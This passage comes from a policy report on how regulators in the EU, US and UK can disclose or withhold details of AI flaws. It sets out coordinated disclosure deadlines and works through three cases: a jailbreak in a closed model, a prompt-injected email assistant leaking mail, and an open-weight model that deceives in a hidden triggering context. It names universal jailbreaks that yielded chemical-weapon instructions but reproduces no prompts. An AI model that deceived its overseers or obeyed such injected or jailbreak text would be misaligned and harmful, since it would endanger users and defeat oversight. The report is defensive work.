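This procedure works only if someone claims confidentiality. The developer in Case A has good reason to mark its internal report confidential, and may well mark embarrassing failure rates too. But a company that reports a jailbreak in a rival's model has little reason to mark it, and the procedure does not require anyone to review what the Commission's own evaluators wrote. Officials therefore need to check a decision for dangerous content themselves, after the companies have marked what they want kept confidential.

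### No duty to publish AI Act decisions

Nothing in the regulation's 15 articles or in *Article 101*, the AI Act's article on fines, requires the European Commission to publish a decision. Under Article 101, the Commission passes information about fines to the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, "as appropriate".

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is stricter. Article 80 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) obliges the Commission to publish its decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, infringements and fines. The Commission must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, while taking into account their legitimate interest in protecting confidential information. Prighter's *Chapter 6* reproduces a similar duty from the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest technology companies.

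The difference could have serious consequences in an emergency. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order urgent measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission would have to publish such an order under the DSA, but under the AI Act it could act and publish almost nothing, as the US Commerce Department did in June.

Even when the Commission must publish a decision, it may not do so quickly. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine on a very large platform under the DSA. The European Commission's decision against X (2025) was marked "SENSITIVE", with instructions to shred copies or delete them securely. Article 80 of the DSA sets no deadline for publication, and by late January the Commission still had not published the decision. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that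 the US House Judiciary Committee then released it. The Commission published its own version months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

Fabbri, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the Commission's findings against X without confidential data. He suspects that the secrecy comes more from habits formed in competition law than from any real risk to business secrets. For example, the decision describes how X's advertising search makes users wait while it checks for updates 100 times. Publishing this detail helps researchers and harms nobody. The same argument leads to a different conclusion for jailbreaks, because a description that lets researchers reproduce the result also lets attackers do so.

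People can also ask the Commission for a document under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, even if there is a public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. The security exception suits a dangerous jailbreak well because it applies regardless of whose secret the jailbreak is.

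Requests can be slow. On 7 January 2026, Joseph McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked for the X decision. The Commission extended its deadline to 16 March because it needed to consult other departments (McNamee, 2026, *decision to impose fine on x*).

### The United States: what the FTC may disclose

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies, including the FTC, to post the final opinions and orders they make in deciding cases. When the FTC settles a case through its own administrative process, its rules also require it to put the complaint and proposed order on the public record for 30 days of comment, so the agency has to decide how the complaint will describe any jailbreak before the company signs the settlement.

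The documents behind a case get much more protection. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 57b–2*, an FTC custodian holds whatever companies hand over in response to a compulsory demand. With some exceptions, only authorised FTC staff may examine this material without the company's consent. Other law enforcement agencies can obtain copies if they certify they will keep them confidential. FOIA does not oblige the FTC to release the material, or anything a company provides voluntarily in place of a compulsory demand. A journalist who requests the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supply in response to October's demands can therefore expect a refusal.

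Another exception allows the FTC to give the material to Congress, but the FTC must immediately notify the company if Congress requests anything the company has designated as confidential. A regulator's confidential document can then become public, as the X decision did when it was released in Washington.

The statute also allows the FTC to use relevant material in its cases. If a company has supplied information outside the compulsory process and marked it confidential, the FTC may disclose the results of its investigation, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A complaint in Case A can therefore describe how the safeguards failed without reproducing the developer's report.

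Once a case begins, the rules of the court or tribunal govern exhibits. In the FTC's own tribunal, a judge can keep a commercial exhibit from the public if disclosure would cause a "clearly defined, serious injury" to the person or company asking for secrecy. The test is harm to the applicant, as in Article 8 of the European regulation. The developer in Case A would probably apply for secrecy and might well succeed. But if the jailbreak came from an outsider and mainly threatened other companies, FTC lawyers would do better to leave the prompts out of the exhibit.

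Section 57b–2 does not protect the FTC's own test results from a FOIA request, and it would not usually protect an ordinary customer complaint. To withhold these, the FTC needs one of FOIA's nine exemptions.

### Why danger alone is not an exemption

None of the nine exemptions applies merely because someone could use the information to cause harm. For decades, though, agencies used Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", to withhold material that could help people break the law.

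The Supreme Court ended that practice on 7 March 2011. In Milner v. Department of the Navy, a man living near a naval base had asked for maps and data about explosives stored there. The Navy refused because it feared for the safety of the base and its neighbours. The Court ruled against the Navy by eight votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. The majority held that "personnel rules" meant rules about employee relations and human resources. The Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* told agencies that the ruling had overturned thirty years of precedent and discussed what they might use instead.

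In *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Navy had a strong security interest and pointed to three other exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified documents, so it is more likely to help the NSA than the FTC. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute exempts, as § 57b–2 does for documents the FTC has demanded. Exemption 7 covers certain law enforcement records. Agencies can also use Exemption 4 for companies' confidential information.

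### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential. To withhold commercial or financial information as confidential, an agency long had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

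The exemption for confidential information favours a developer that gives an agency an internal jailbreak report. The developer need not prove that rivals would profit from the report, only that it keeps the report private and, perhaps, that the agency promised to do the same. The exemption is much weaker for a jailbreak that a researcher has reported and plans to publish. It does not cover a jailbreak that government testers discovered themselves, because they did not obtain it from a "person" as the law uses the term. A prompt that already circulates online is no longer confidential.

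### Exemptions 7(E) and 7(F): law enforcement records

Exemption 7 applies only to records "compiled for law enforcement purposes". The leading case on security information is about two dams, Amistad and Falcon, on the Rio Grande between the United States and Mexico. A non-profit group, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), believed that the US agency responsible for the dams was mismanaging them, and asked for its records. The agency released many of them but withheld an expert report on possible structural defects at Amistad, its emergency plans for both dams, and maps of the land that would flood if the dams broke.

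In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section* (Kavanaugh, 2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that law enforcement includes civil and criminal enforcement as well as crime prevention. An agency need not have compiled a record for enforcement originally, as long as it gathers or uses the record for that purpose before claiming the exemption. Records from an FTC investigation into deceptive advertising should qualify. Results from routine CAISI testing are less certain to qualify unless investigators later use them.

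The agency must also show that release would cause one of the harms listed in Exemption 7. Exemption 7(E) covers records that would disclose investigators' techniques and procedures. It also covers records that would disclose their guidelines, if release could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law. The court called the circumvention requirement "a relatively low bar" and allowed the agency to withhold the emergency plans because criminals could use them to obstruct a rescue or an investigation.

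A jailbreak is a way to defeat safeguards, so it does not automatically count as an investigative technique. The exemption fits best when the government's testers devised the prompts, because releasing them would reveal how the testers work. It fits less well when a developer's report describes what someone else did. An FTC lawyer could argue that attackers would use the prompts to break the law, but would first have to show that releasing the prompts would disclose something about enforcement methods.

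Exemption 7(F) covers law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The court read this broadly and let the agency withhold the flood maps because attackers could use them to choose the dam whose failure would do the most damage. The agency had evidence of an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam, but Kavanaugh wrote that an agency does not always need concrete evidence, as long as it reasonably estimates that someone could misuse the information.

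A jailbreak that gets a model to help build a biological weapon or shut down hospitals would probably meet that test. One that helps with card fraud probably would not, because losing money doesn't endanger anyone's physical safety. Officials should therefore record the kind of harm a jailbreak makes possible as well as its severity grade. Courts may also defer less to the FTC's predictions about a chatbot than they did to an agency that manages dams, because Kavanaugh relied partly on judges' habit of deferring to the executive on national security, and the FTC is a consumer protection agency.

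Reading Exemption 7 this broadly can keep safety information from the people at risk. PEER complained that the ruling would stop communities from learning about plans to deal with chemical spills, and noted that outside reviews had found both dams in "urgent" need of repair. People downstream had as much reason to want the emergency plans as an attacker did, and the customers of an insecure AI product may be in a similar position.

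### Expert reports and partial release

Of the three sets of records, the expert report on Amistad's defects most resembles an AI evaluation, but the court did not decide whether the agency had to release it. The agency had claimed Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations. PEER said that Mexican officials had helped write the report, and the judges sent the case back to determine whether that was true. They left open whether a report with foreign co-authors could count as internal. A US agency that tests a model with the UK AI Security Institute could face the same question.

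Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold information under these exemptions only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If an evaluation report contains ten dangerous prompts along with test dates, success rates and a description of the harm, the prompts would not justify withholding all the other information.

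FOIA's exemptions generally allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. The FTC could therefore choose to release its own testers' prompts even if exemption 7(E) or 7(F) applied. It can't choose to release companies' trade secrets, even harmless ones, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose them without legal authority.

### The three cases under FOIA

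In Case A, § 57b–2 protects the developer's report from disclosure if the FTC demanded it, so the agency does not need to argue that the prompts are dangerous. If the developer had given the report to CAISI voluntarily, Exemption 4 would be the natural basis for withholding it.

In Case B, where an email assistant leaks mailbox data, a customer, not the software firm, reported the flaw, so Exemption 4 is doubtful. The complaint contains nothing about the FTC's methods, so Exemption 7(E) probably does not apply. Exemption 7(F) covers physical danger, which a leaked mailbox would rarely cause. While the case is open, the agency can withhold the complaint under Exemption 7(A), which covers records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. That protection ends with the case. If the flaw can still be exploited then, the agency may have no good ground for withholding the complaint,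 so it has reason to get the flaw fixed before closing the case.

In Case C, the deceptive open-weight model, the regulator's own evaluators discovered the behaviour, so no company can claim it as a secret. Exemption 7(E) might protect the evaluators' test method, but it is less clear that the exemption would protect the context itself. Exemption 7(F) would apply only if the deception could put someone in physical danger, for example by misleading patients about a medicine. A US agency might therefore have to release the context to anyone who asks, even if the agency had left it out of its published decision.

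### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts those reports from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

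An official can withhold a jailbreak from the annual report on safety grounds, even if it is not a trade secret. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and they may redact what they publish on the same four grounds that apply to the annual report. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

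But the office will probably learn of few jailbreaks this way. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must usually involve injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that finds a jailbreak before anyone misuses it will usually have no incident to report. The annual report is also less useful to customers because it aggregates incidents and does not name the products they might need to switch off.

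New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold records if releasing them could endanger someone's life or safety. A second exemption covers records whose release would jeopardise the security of computer systems belonging to the agency or to an organisation that has shared information with it. That exemption would suit Case B well if the software firm had reported the flaw itself.

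Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor's working papers could contain the same kind of material as a regulator's evaluation, so officials should find out which exemption would cover the papers before they receive them.

When a state attorney general takes a developer to court, anything the attorney general files is normally public unless a judge seals it. An exemption from public records law does not by itself seal an exhibit.

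### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI regulator. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could obtain details of a flaw like the one in Case B because it exposes personal data. Section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for the Commissioner or the Commissioner's staff to knowingly or recklessly disclose information without lawful authority if they obtained it through their work, it relates to an identifiable person or business, and it is not already public.

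The Commissioner has lawful authority to disclose information if the person or business concerned consents, or if disclosure is necessary for the Commissioner's functions or for legal proceedings. Disclosure is also lawful if it is necessary in the public interest, taking into account the rights and interests of everyone affected. This would allow the Commissioner to warn the leaking assistant's customers if the firm refused to do so. The Commissioner would have to explain why the public needed each detail in the warning. Few customers would need the wording of the attacker's email, for example.

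The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to requests from the public. Where section 132 prohibits disclosure, the Act provides an absolute exemption, so the authority does not weigh the public interest again. Two other exemptions could cover details of a dangerous jailbreak. Section 31 applies if release would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, and section 24 applies if secrecy is required to safeguard national security. Under either exemption, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

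Section 31 fits a jailbreak better than the American exemptions do because it does not depend on who owns the prompt, whether the prompt reveals an investigator's methods, or whether anyone's life is at risk. It could cover a prompt that helps with card fraud, which Exemption 7(F) probably would not.

### How much choice each regulator has

| Regulator | Must publish | Must withhold | Free to decide |
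|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | No decisions, but it must answer requests for documents | Business secrets, unless an overriding interest favours disclosure; documents whose release would undermine public security | Whether and when to publish a decision, how to describe the failure, and when to warn the public |
| FTC | Final opinions and orders; proposed administrative settlements | Trade secrets; documents it has demanded from companies, except for permitted uses such as legal proceedings | How much detail a complaint gives; whether to use exemptions 7(E) and 7(F) for its own test results |
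| California's Office of Emergency Services | An annual summary of incidents from 2027 | Anything in the summary that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | How to group incidents and how much to explain about each group |
| UK Information Commissioner | No details of individual flaws, unless an information request succeeds | Non-public information about an identifiable business, without lawful authority | Whether the public interest makes disclosure necessary, and how much detail that justifies |

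## Whom to tell before publication, and how long to wait

A regulator that published the details of a flaw on the day investigators confirmed it, even where the law allowed this, would help attackers before anyone could repair the flaw. Software companies and security researchers avoid this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. During that period, called the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it confidential. Regulators can adopt much of this practice, but they also owe the accused company a fair hearing, and some AI flaws have no patch to wait for.

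### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder starts by sending the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partners, including the NSA, advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days. It also advises keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

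The vendor then confirms that the flaw is real and works out who else has it, since other companies may use the same code. It writes a fix and, ideally, lets the finder check it. Finally, it releases the fix and tells customers in a public advisory how serious the flaw is and what to do. CISA and its partners warn against skipping the advisory, because customers are far less likely to install a fix if they don't know what it is for.

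A coordinator can help if the flaw affects many companies or the vendor doesn't answer. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability disclosures since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff try to verify a report before they contact the vendor, and may decline a valid report if it is minor or they lack time.

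Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC shares information about a vulnerability with anyone it trusts who can help fix it. That often includes vendors whose products are not vulnerable, and critical infrastructure operators if they seem to be at risk. CERT/CC warns vendors before it publishes and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment. A regulator could do the same for an accused developer that disputes how serious a flaw is.

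### The usual deadlines

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits until 30 days after the release to publish the details, so that users have time to install the patch. A flaw patched on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 77. If day 90 arrives without a patch, the team publishes at once, unless the vendor has promised a patch within the next 14 days.

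| Organisation | Time before publication | If attackers already use the flaw | After a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | Probably sooner | No standard extra wait |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, with up to 14 more if a patch is close | 7 days, with up to 3 more | Details follow after 30 days |
| Anthropic, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, with up to 14 more | 7 days, with up to 7 more | Full technical details usually follow after 30 days |
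| OpenAI | No fixed period | May publish without the vendor's consent | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires about a week after it reports a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, wanted to help companies that build on other firms' components, because they often learn late that a fix exists. The team withholds anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026.

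Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. From 2027, the policy will replace a 90-day deadline with the shorter periods in the table. If a vendor does not respond within 15 days, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. By contrast, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to no timetable but lists circumstances in which it may publish without consent, for example if the vendor has not acted diligently.

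AI is the main reason for shortening these periods. Long embargoes rest on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this no longer holds. But AI has also given vendors more flaws to repair. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. Many of the reports were recent and some may have been false alarms, but a shorter deadline will not give volunteer maintainers more time to make repairs.

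Project Zero's extra 30 days make sense for software that users must update themselves. A closed model doesn't need the extra wait, because its developer can update it for everyone at once. Many copies of an open-weight model will never receive an update, however long the regulator waits.

### When the developer is also the accused

A security researcher can usually treat a vendor as a partner, but a regulator may be asking a company to repair a flaw while preparing to fine it for the same flaw. The legal timetable was also not designed for repairs.

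Under Regulation 2026/1755, a company has at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings. It cannot see the case file until the findings arrive, and it may have had to switch off logging of the Commission's tests. The company might therefore keep selling a model for months without knowing that the Commission's evaluators had found a way to trigger dangerous behavior in it.

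To prevent this, the evaluators should send a technical warning as soon as they have confirmed the flaw, separately from any legal charge. The rule on access to the file does not appear to prohibit such a warning, because it can explain how to reproduce the failure without disclosing the Commission's documents or legal reasoning. The 21 days would still start with the preliminary findings. Officials should not treat that period as an embargo, because it is for preparing a defence.

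The regulator could lose evidence if the developer changes the model as soon as it is warned, so investigators should finish recording their tests before they send anything. They can also ask the developer to keep the old version available for testing. The European Commission can request the same access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model's parameters.

The developer might later dispute when the evaluators found the vulnerability. Anthropic guards against such disputes over the software flaws it finds by publishing a hash of each finding, a short string of characters computed from the full text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A regulator could give the developer a hash of its test results on the day it completes them. It should add a long random string to the text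 first, or someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.

The company's lawyers may still worry that a warning will be used against their client. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks, because the records might later help prove negligence. A regulator can reduce this problem by sending the warning to a named engineer as well as the legal department, and by stating that a request for repairs is not a finding of infringement. If the company does nothing, a regulator has stronger powers than a researcher. The Commission can order urgent measures based on an initial finding of infringement if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

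Because a company has the right to be heard, the regulator should wait for its answer before publicly stating that it broke the law. The regulator can still warn customers before then that the company's email assistant leaks messages and that they should switch it off.

### Rivals who are not party to the case

Jailbreaks often rely on weaknesses that several companies' models share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. A method found in one company's file could easily work on another company's product.

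Other developers then need a warning, but the file may contain the accused company's confidential information. The simplest solution is to ask that company to warn its competitors or to let the regulator do so. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers would tell each other about significant risks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share such information, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

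If the company refuses, the regulator's testers could write their own prompts to look for the weakness in other models. Their results would then not come from the company's documents, although lawyers should check whether the documents had guided the tests too closely. A prompt sent to a competitor's public service may also end up in that competitor's logs.

Security organisations disagree about how many people to tell during an embargo. CERT/CC shares reports fairly widely, but Project Zero normally refuses to share them with third parties, even those the flaw affects. In its FAQ, Google Project Zero (2019) explains that such sharing has led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

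Wider sharing makes more sense for a jailbreak in a leading model. Only a few companies build comparable models, and each must repair its own. The regulator should tell them all on the same day, because a company that hears later has less time before publication. The warning should go to the people who run each company's safeguards. It needs only enough detail for them to test their own model, and does not have to name the accused developer.

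### Where to report a flaw

A regulator can always write to a company's legal department, but the engineers who can fix the flaw may be hard to reach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the public disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They searched company websites and the main platforms for reporting flaws, and found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

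Among policies that addressed AI, companies' willingness to accept a report depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | How often policies accepted it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Prompt injection, in which text that a model reads hijacks its behaviour | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact | 17% |

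Piao and colleagues class 46 companies, typically those that build models, as proactive because they specify which AI reports they want. Another 115, often makers of AI applications, accept security reports but do not mention AI. The remaining 103 either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. The study covers written policies, so it cannot show how companies handle the reports they receive. Some companies have also changed their rules since the study. For example, OpenAI now runs a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts serious safety problems even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities.

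A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who find flaws, but it may also restrict whom they can tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of two programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside its programme without express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither set of terms clearly allows a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

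A researcher who has signed one of these agreements may be afraid to approach regulators, but officials can instead ask the developer for the reports submitted to its bounty programme. CISA and its partners advise vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic has relaxed some of its terms. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing an agreement. They may also tell other affected companies, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic also began letting partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws, share their findings with regulators and others.

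Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for such reports. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, and it would release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. This would appeal to a regulator because someone outside the case could warn the accused company's rivals. Nobody has built the full clearinghouse yet.

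The nearest thing so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage, and it depends on developers choosing to respond.

The US government also has a clearinghouse, but designed it to help find and patch software flaws. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told the Treasury secretary and other officials to set up a voluntary clearinghouse within 30 days. Its tasks are to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", check the results and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, and again referred to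 cybersecurity vulnerabilities and patches.

Gold Eagle could therefore help with a flaw like the one in Artifactory, or with the software side of a leaking assistant. An official with a pure jailbreak should ask whether Gold Eagle's staff will accept the report before sending any prompts. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle adds to CISA's existing disclosure programme and does not replace it. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act should use CISA's newer portal, VINCE-NT. Since 17 November 2026, VINCE-NT has been the only route for reports to CISA, though CERT/CC still accepts reports meant for CERT/CC itself.

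Regulators should also check how they may use information from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Wiley Rein notes that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers companies some protection from regulatory enforcement. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. If the protection applies, an agency may be unable to base a case on a flaw that a company disclosed through the clearinghouse.

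### When the news gets out early

A flaw can become public before anyone has fixed it. When the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, the press described their contents the next morning. A case file on a flaw could leak just as quickly.

Attackers may also find the flaw on their own during an embargo, so CISA and its partners caution that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce the risk.

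Customers can often protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. A regulator should therefore write a short emergency notice on the first day of an embargo, while there is time to check it. The notice would name the product, list what customers should switch off or restrict, and give a time for the next update. It would not describe the method of attack or confirm which of several rumours was right.

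Someone must also have the authority to release the notice within hours in case the information leaks. CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, and an enforcement case can involve outside lawyers, expert witnesses and several agencies as well as engineers. Each person should receive only the information they need. For example, a cloud company scheduling an urgent update may need to know the date and the product, but not the prompt.

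If a flaw leaks, officials should acknowledge it, but they should not automatically publish its details. If only a rumour has leaked, the emergency notice is enough. If the working method is circulating, officials can explain more, because customers and other developers then need the information as much as attackers do.

### When the developer never fixes the flaw

Before Google's Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Over more than a decade, many fixes took longer than six months and some flaws went unfixed. Vendors responded much better to a fixed deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before it published the details. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

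Those numbers don't prove that the deadline caused every quick repair, since Google is a powerful company and vendors' security teams have improved for other reasons. But Google's team also saw one vendor respond 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years. Some fixes still arrive late. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

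An accused developer has an extra reason to delay publication, because a public description of the flaw could damage its defence. Without an end date, it could keep asking for another month until the case closed. A regulator should set the publication date in its first warning, and allow one short extension only if the developer shows that it is close to a working fix.

If a jailbreak still works on that date, the regulator should publish the product's name, the kind of harm and what customers can do, but withhold the prompt. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes technical details even if there is no patch, partly because most of its reports describe one component of an attack and attackers would need substantial further work to use it. That reason is weaker for a jailbreak prompt, which may need no further work.

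The same deadline should apply if the developer says the behaviour is not a flaw. When a vendor refuses to fix something, Project Zero publishes the report marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It has found that this makes vendors examine reports more carefully. A regulator can publish the developer's explanation beside its own warning, and can order a repair if the law allows.

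### Timetables for the three cases

The timetable below adapts the software deadlines to the three invented cases. Nobody has tested these periods on jailbreaks or misaligned models, so officials should be ready to change them. Day 0 is the day the regulator confirms the flaw. If there is evidence of attackers already using the flaw, the regulator should warn customers immediately.

| Time | Case A: jailbreak in a closed model | Case B: leaking email assistant | Case C: deceptive open-weight model |
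|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Ask the developer what it has fixed; seek consent to warn rivals | Tell the software firm, the model's developer and the customer who complained | Tell the model's developer how to reproduce the deception |
| By day 7 | Warn all affected rivals on the same day | Warn all customers unless the firm has stopped the leak | Tell the main download sites to expect a new version |
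| By day 30 | Test every repaired model with reworded prompts | Check the fix and test similar assistants | Corrected version released, with a public alert |
| By day 45 | Describe the failure publicly, without the prompts | Publish the type of flaw and the affected versions | Decide whether to name the triggering context |

In Case A, the developer wrote the internal report, so it has known about the jailbreak for some time. The regulator should first find out whether the prompts still work. It should then share them only with the developer's safeguards team, the equivalent teams at other companies whose models are affected, and a government testing body that can check the repairs under a duty of confidentiality.

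The regulator can file its deception complaint before the 45 days are up if the complaint states only that testers got past the safeguards and what kind of help the model then gave. The regulator should wait to explain how the technique works until the repairs have withstood reworded versions of it. If one rival's model is still vulnerable on day 45, the regulator can publish what it knows about the accused company's model and leave out any detail that would help someone attack the rival's.

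Case B is more urgent because a stranger can read customers' mail without their knowledge. The software firm can probably act within days by removing the assistant's permission to send data outside the company, even if a proper repair takes longer. The regulator should tell the model's developer on the same day it tells the software firm, since other firms may have built assistants with the same weakness. If the software firm does not reply within three business days, the regulator can ask CISA or CERT/CC to help reach it.

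The regulator should immediately tell the customer who complained to switch the assistant off. That customer has signed no embargo and may speak to the press at any time, so the regulator should also explain why staying silent for a few days would help and when the silence will end. If the firm runs the assistant on its own servers, its fix will reach all customers at the same time. If customers must install an update, the regulator should publish the general warning without waiting but hold back the technical details until 30 days after the update appears, even if that is later than day 45.

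In Case C, the regulator's evaluators discovered the deception themselves, so the developer may not know about it. Once told, the developer can train a corrected version and check that the deception has not moved to another context. Sites that host the model can prepare to offer the new version by default and mark the old one as unsafe. The largest known users and companies that sell modified versions can schedule an update. For most of this work, they need to know that a correction is coming, but not what triggers the deception.

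Waiting can therefore achieve quite a lot in the first few weeks, even though it cannot recall any copies. It also gives the evaluators time to write a test that businesses can run on their own copies. The test may reveal the triggering context, so officials should decide how to distribute it before issuing the alert.

Waiting achieves much less after the corrected version appears. Businesses that the developer cannot identify will learn about the problem only from a public announcement. Project Zero has found that attackers study software patches and quickly work out the flaws behind them. Attackers could similarly compare the old and new models, looking for requests that the two answer differently. That may be harder than analysing a patch, but the context is unlikely to stay secret indefinitely.

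The alert on day 30 should therefore name the model, explain what kind of deception the evaluators found and recommend the corrected version. It should also tell anyone who cannot update to stop using the old version where its deception could do serious harm. If the developer has no corrected version by then, the alert should still go out, because people who already hold copies can at least stop relying on them.

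## How much published detail helps attackers

When an embargo ends, the regulator still has to decide whether to say only that a safeguard failed or also explain how. That decision depends partly on how many more attacks the explanation would cause. Most of the evidence concerns software flaws, which researchers have studied for more than twenty years. It is useful, but much of it is old, and it mainly compares publishing a flaw with keeping it secret, or publishing early with publishing late. Officials usually want to know how much difference the extra detail makes, which is a narrower question.

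### What happens to attacks after publication

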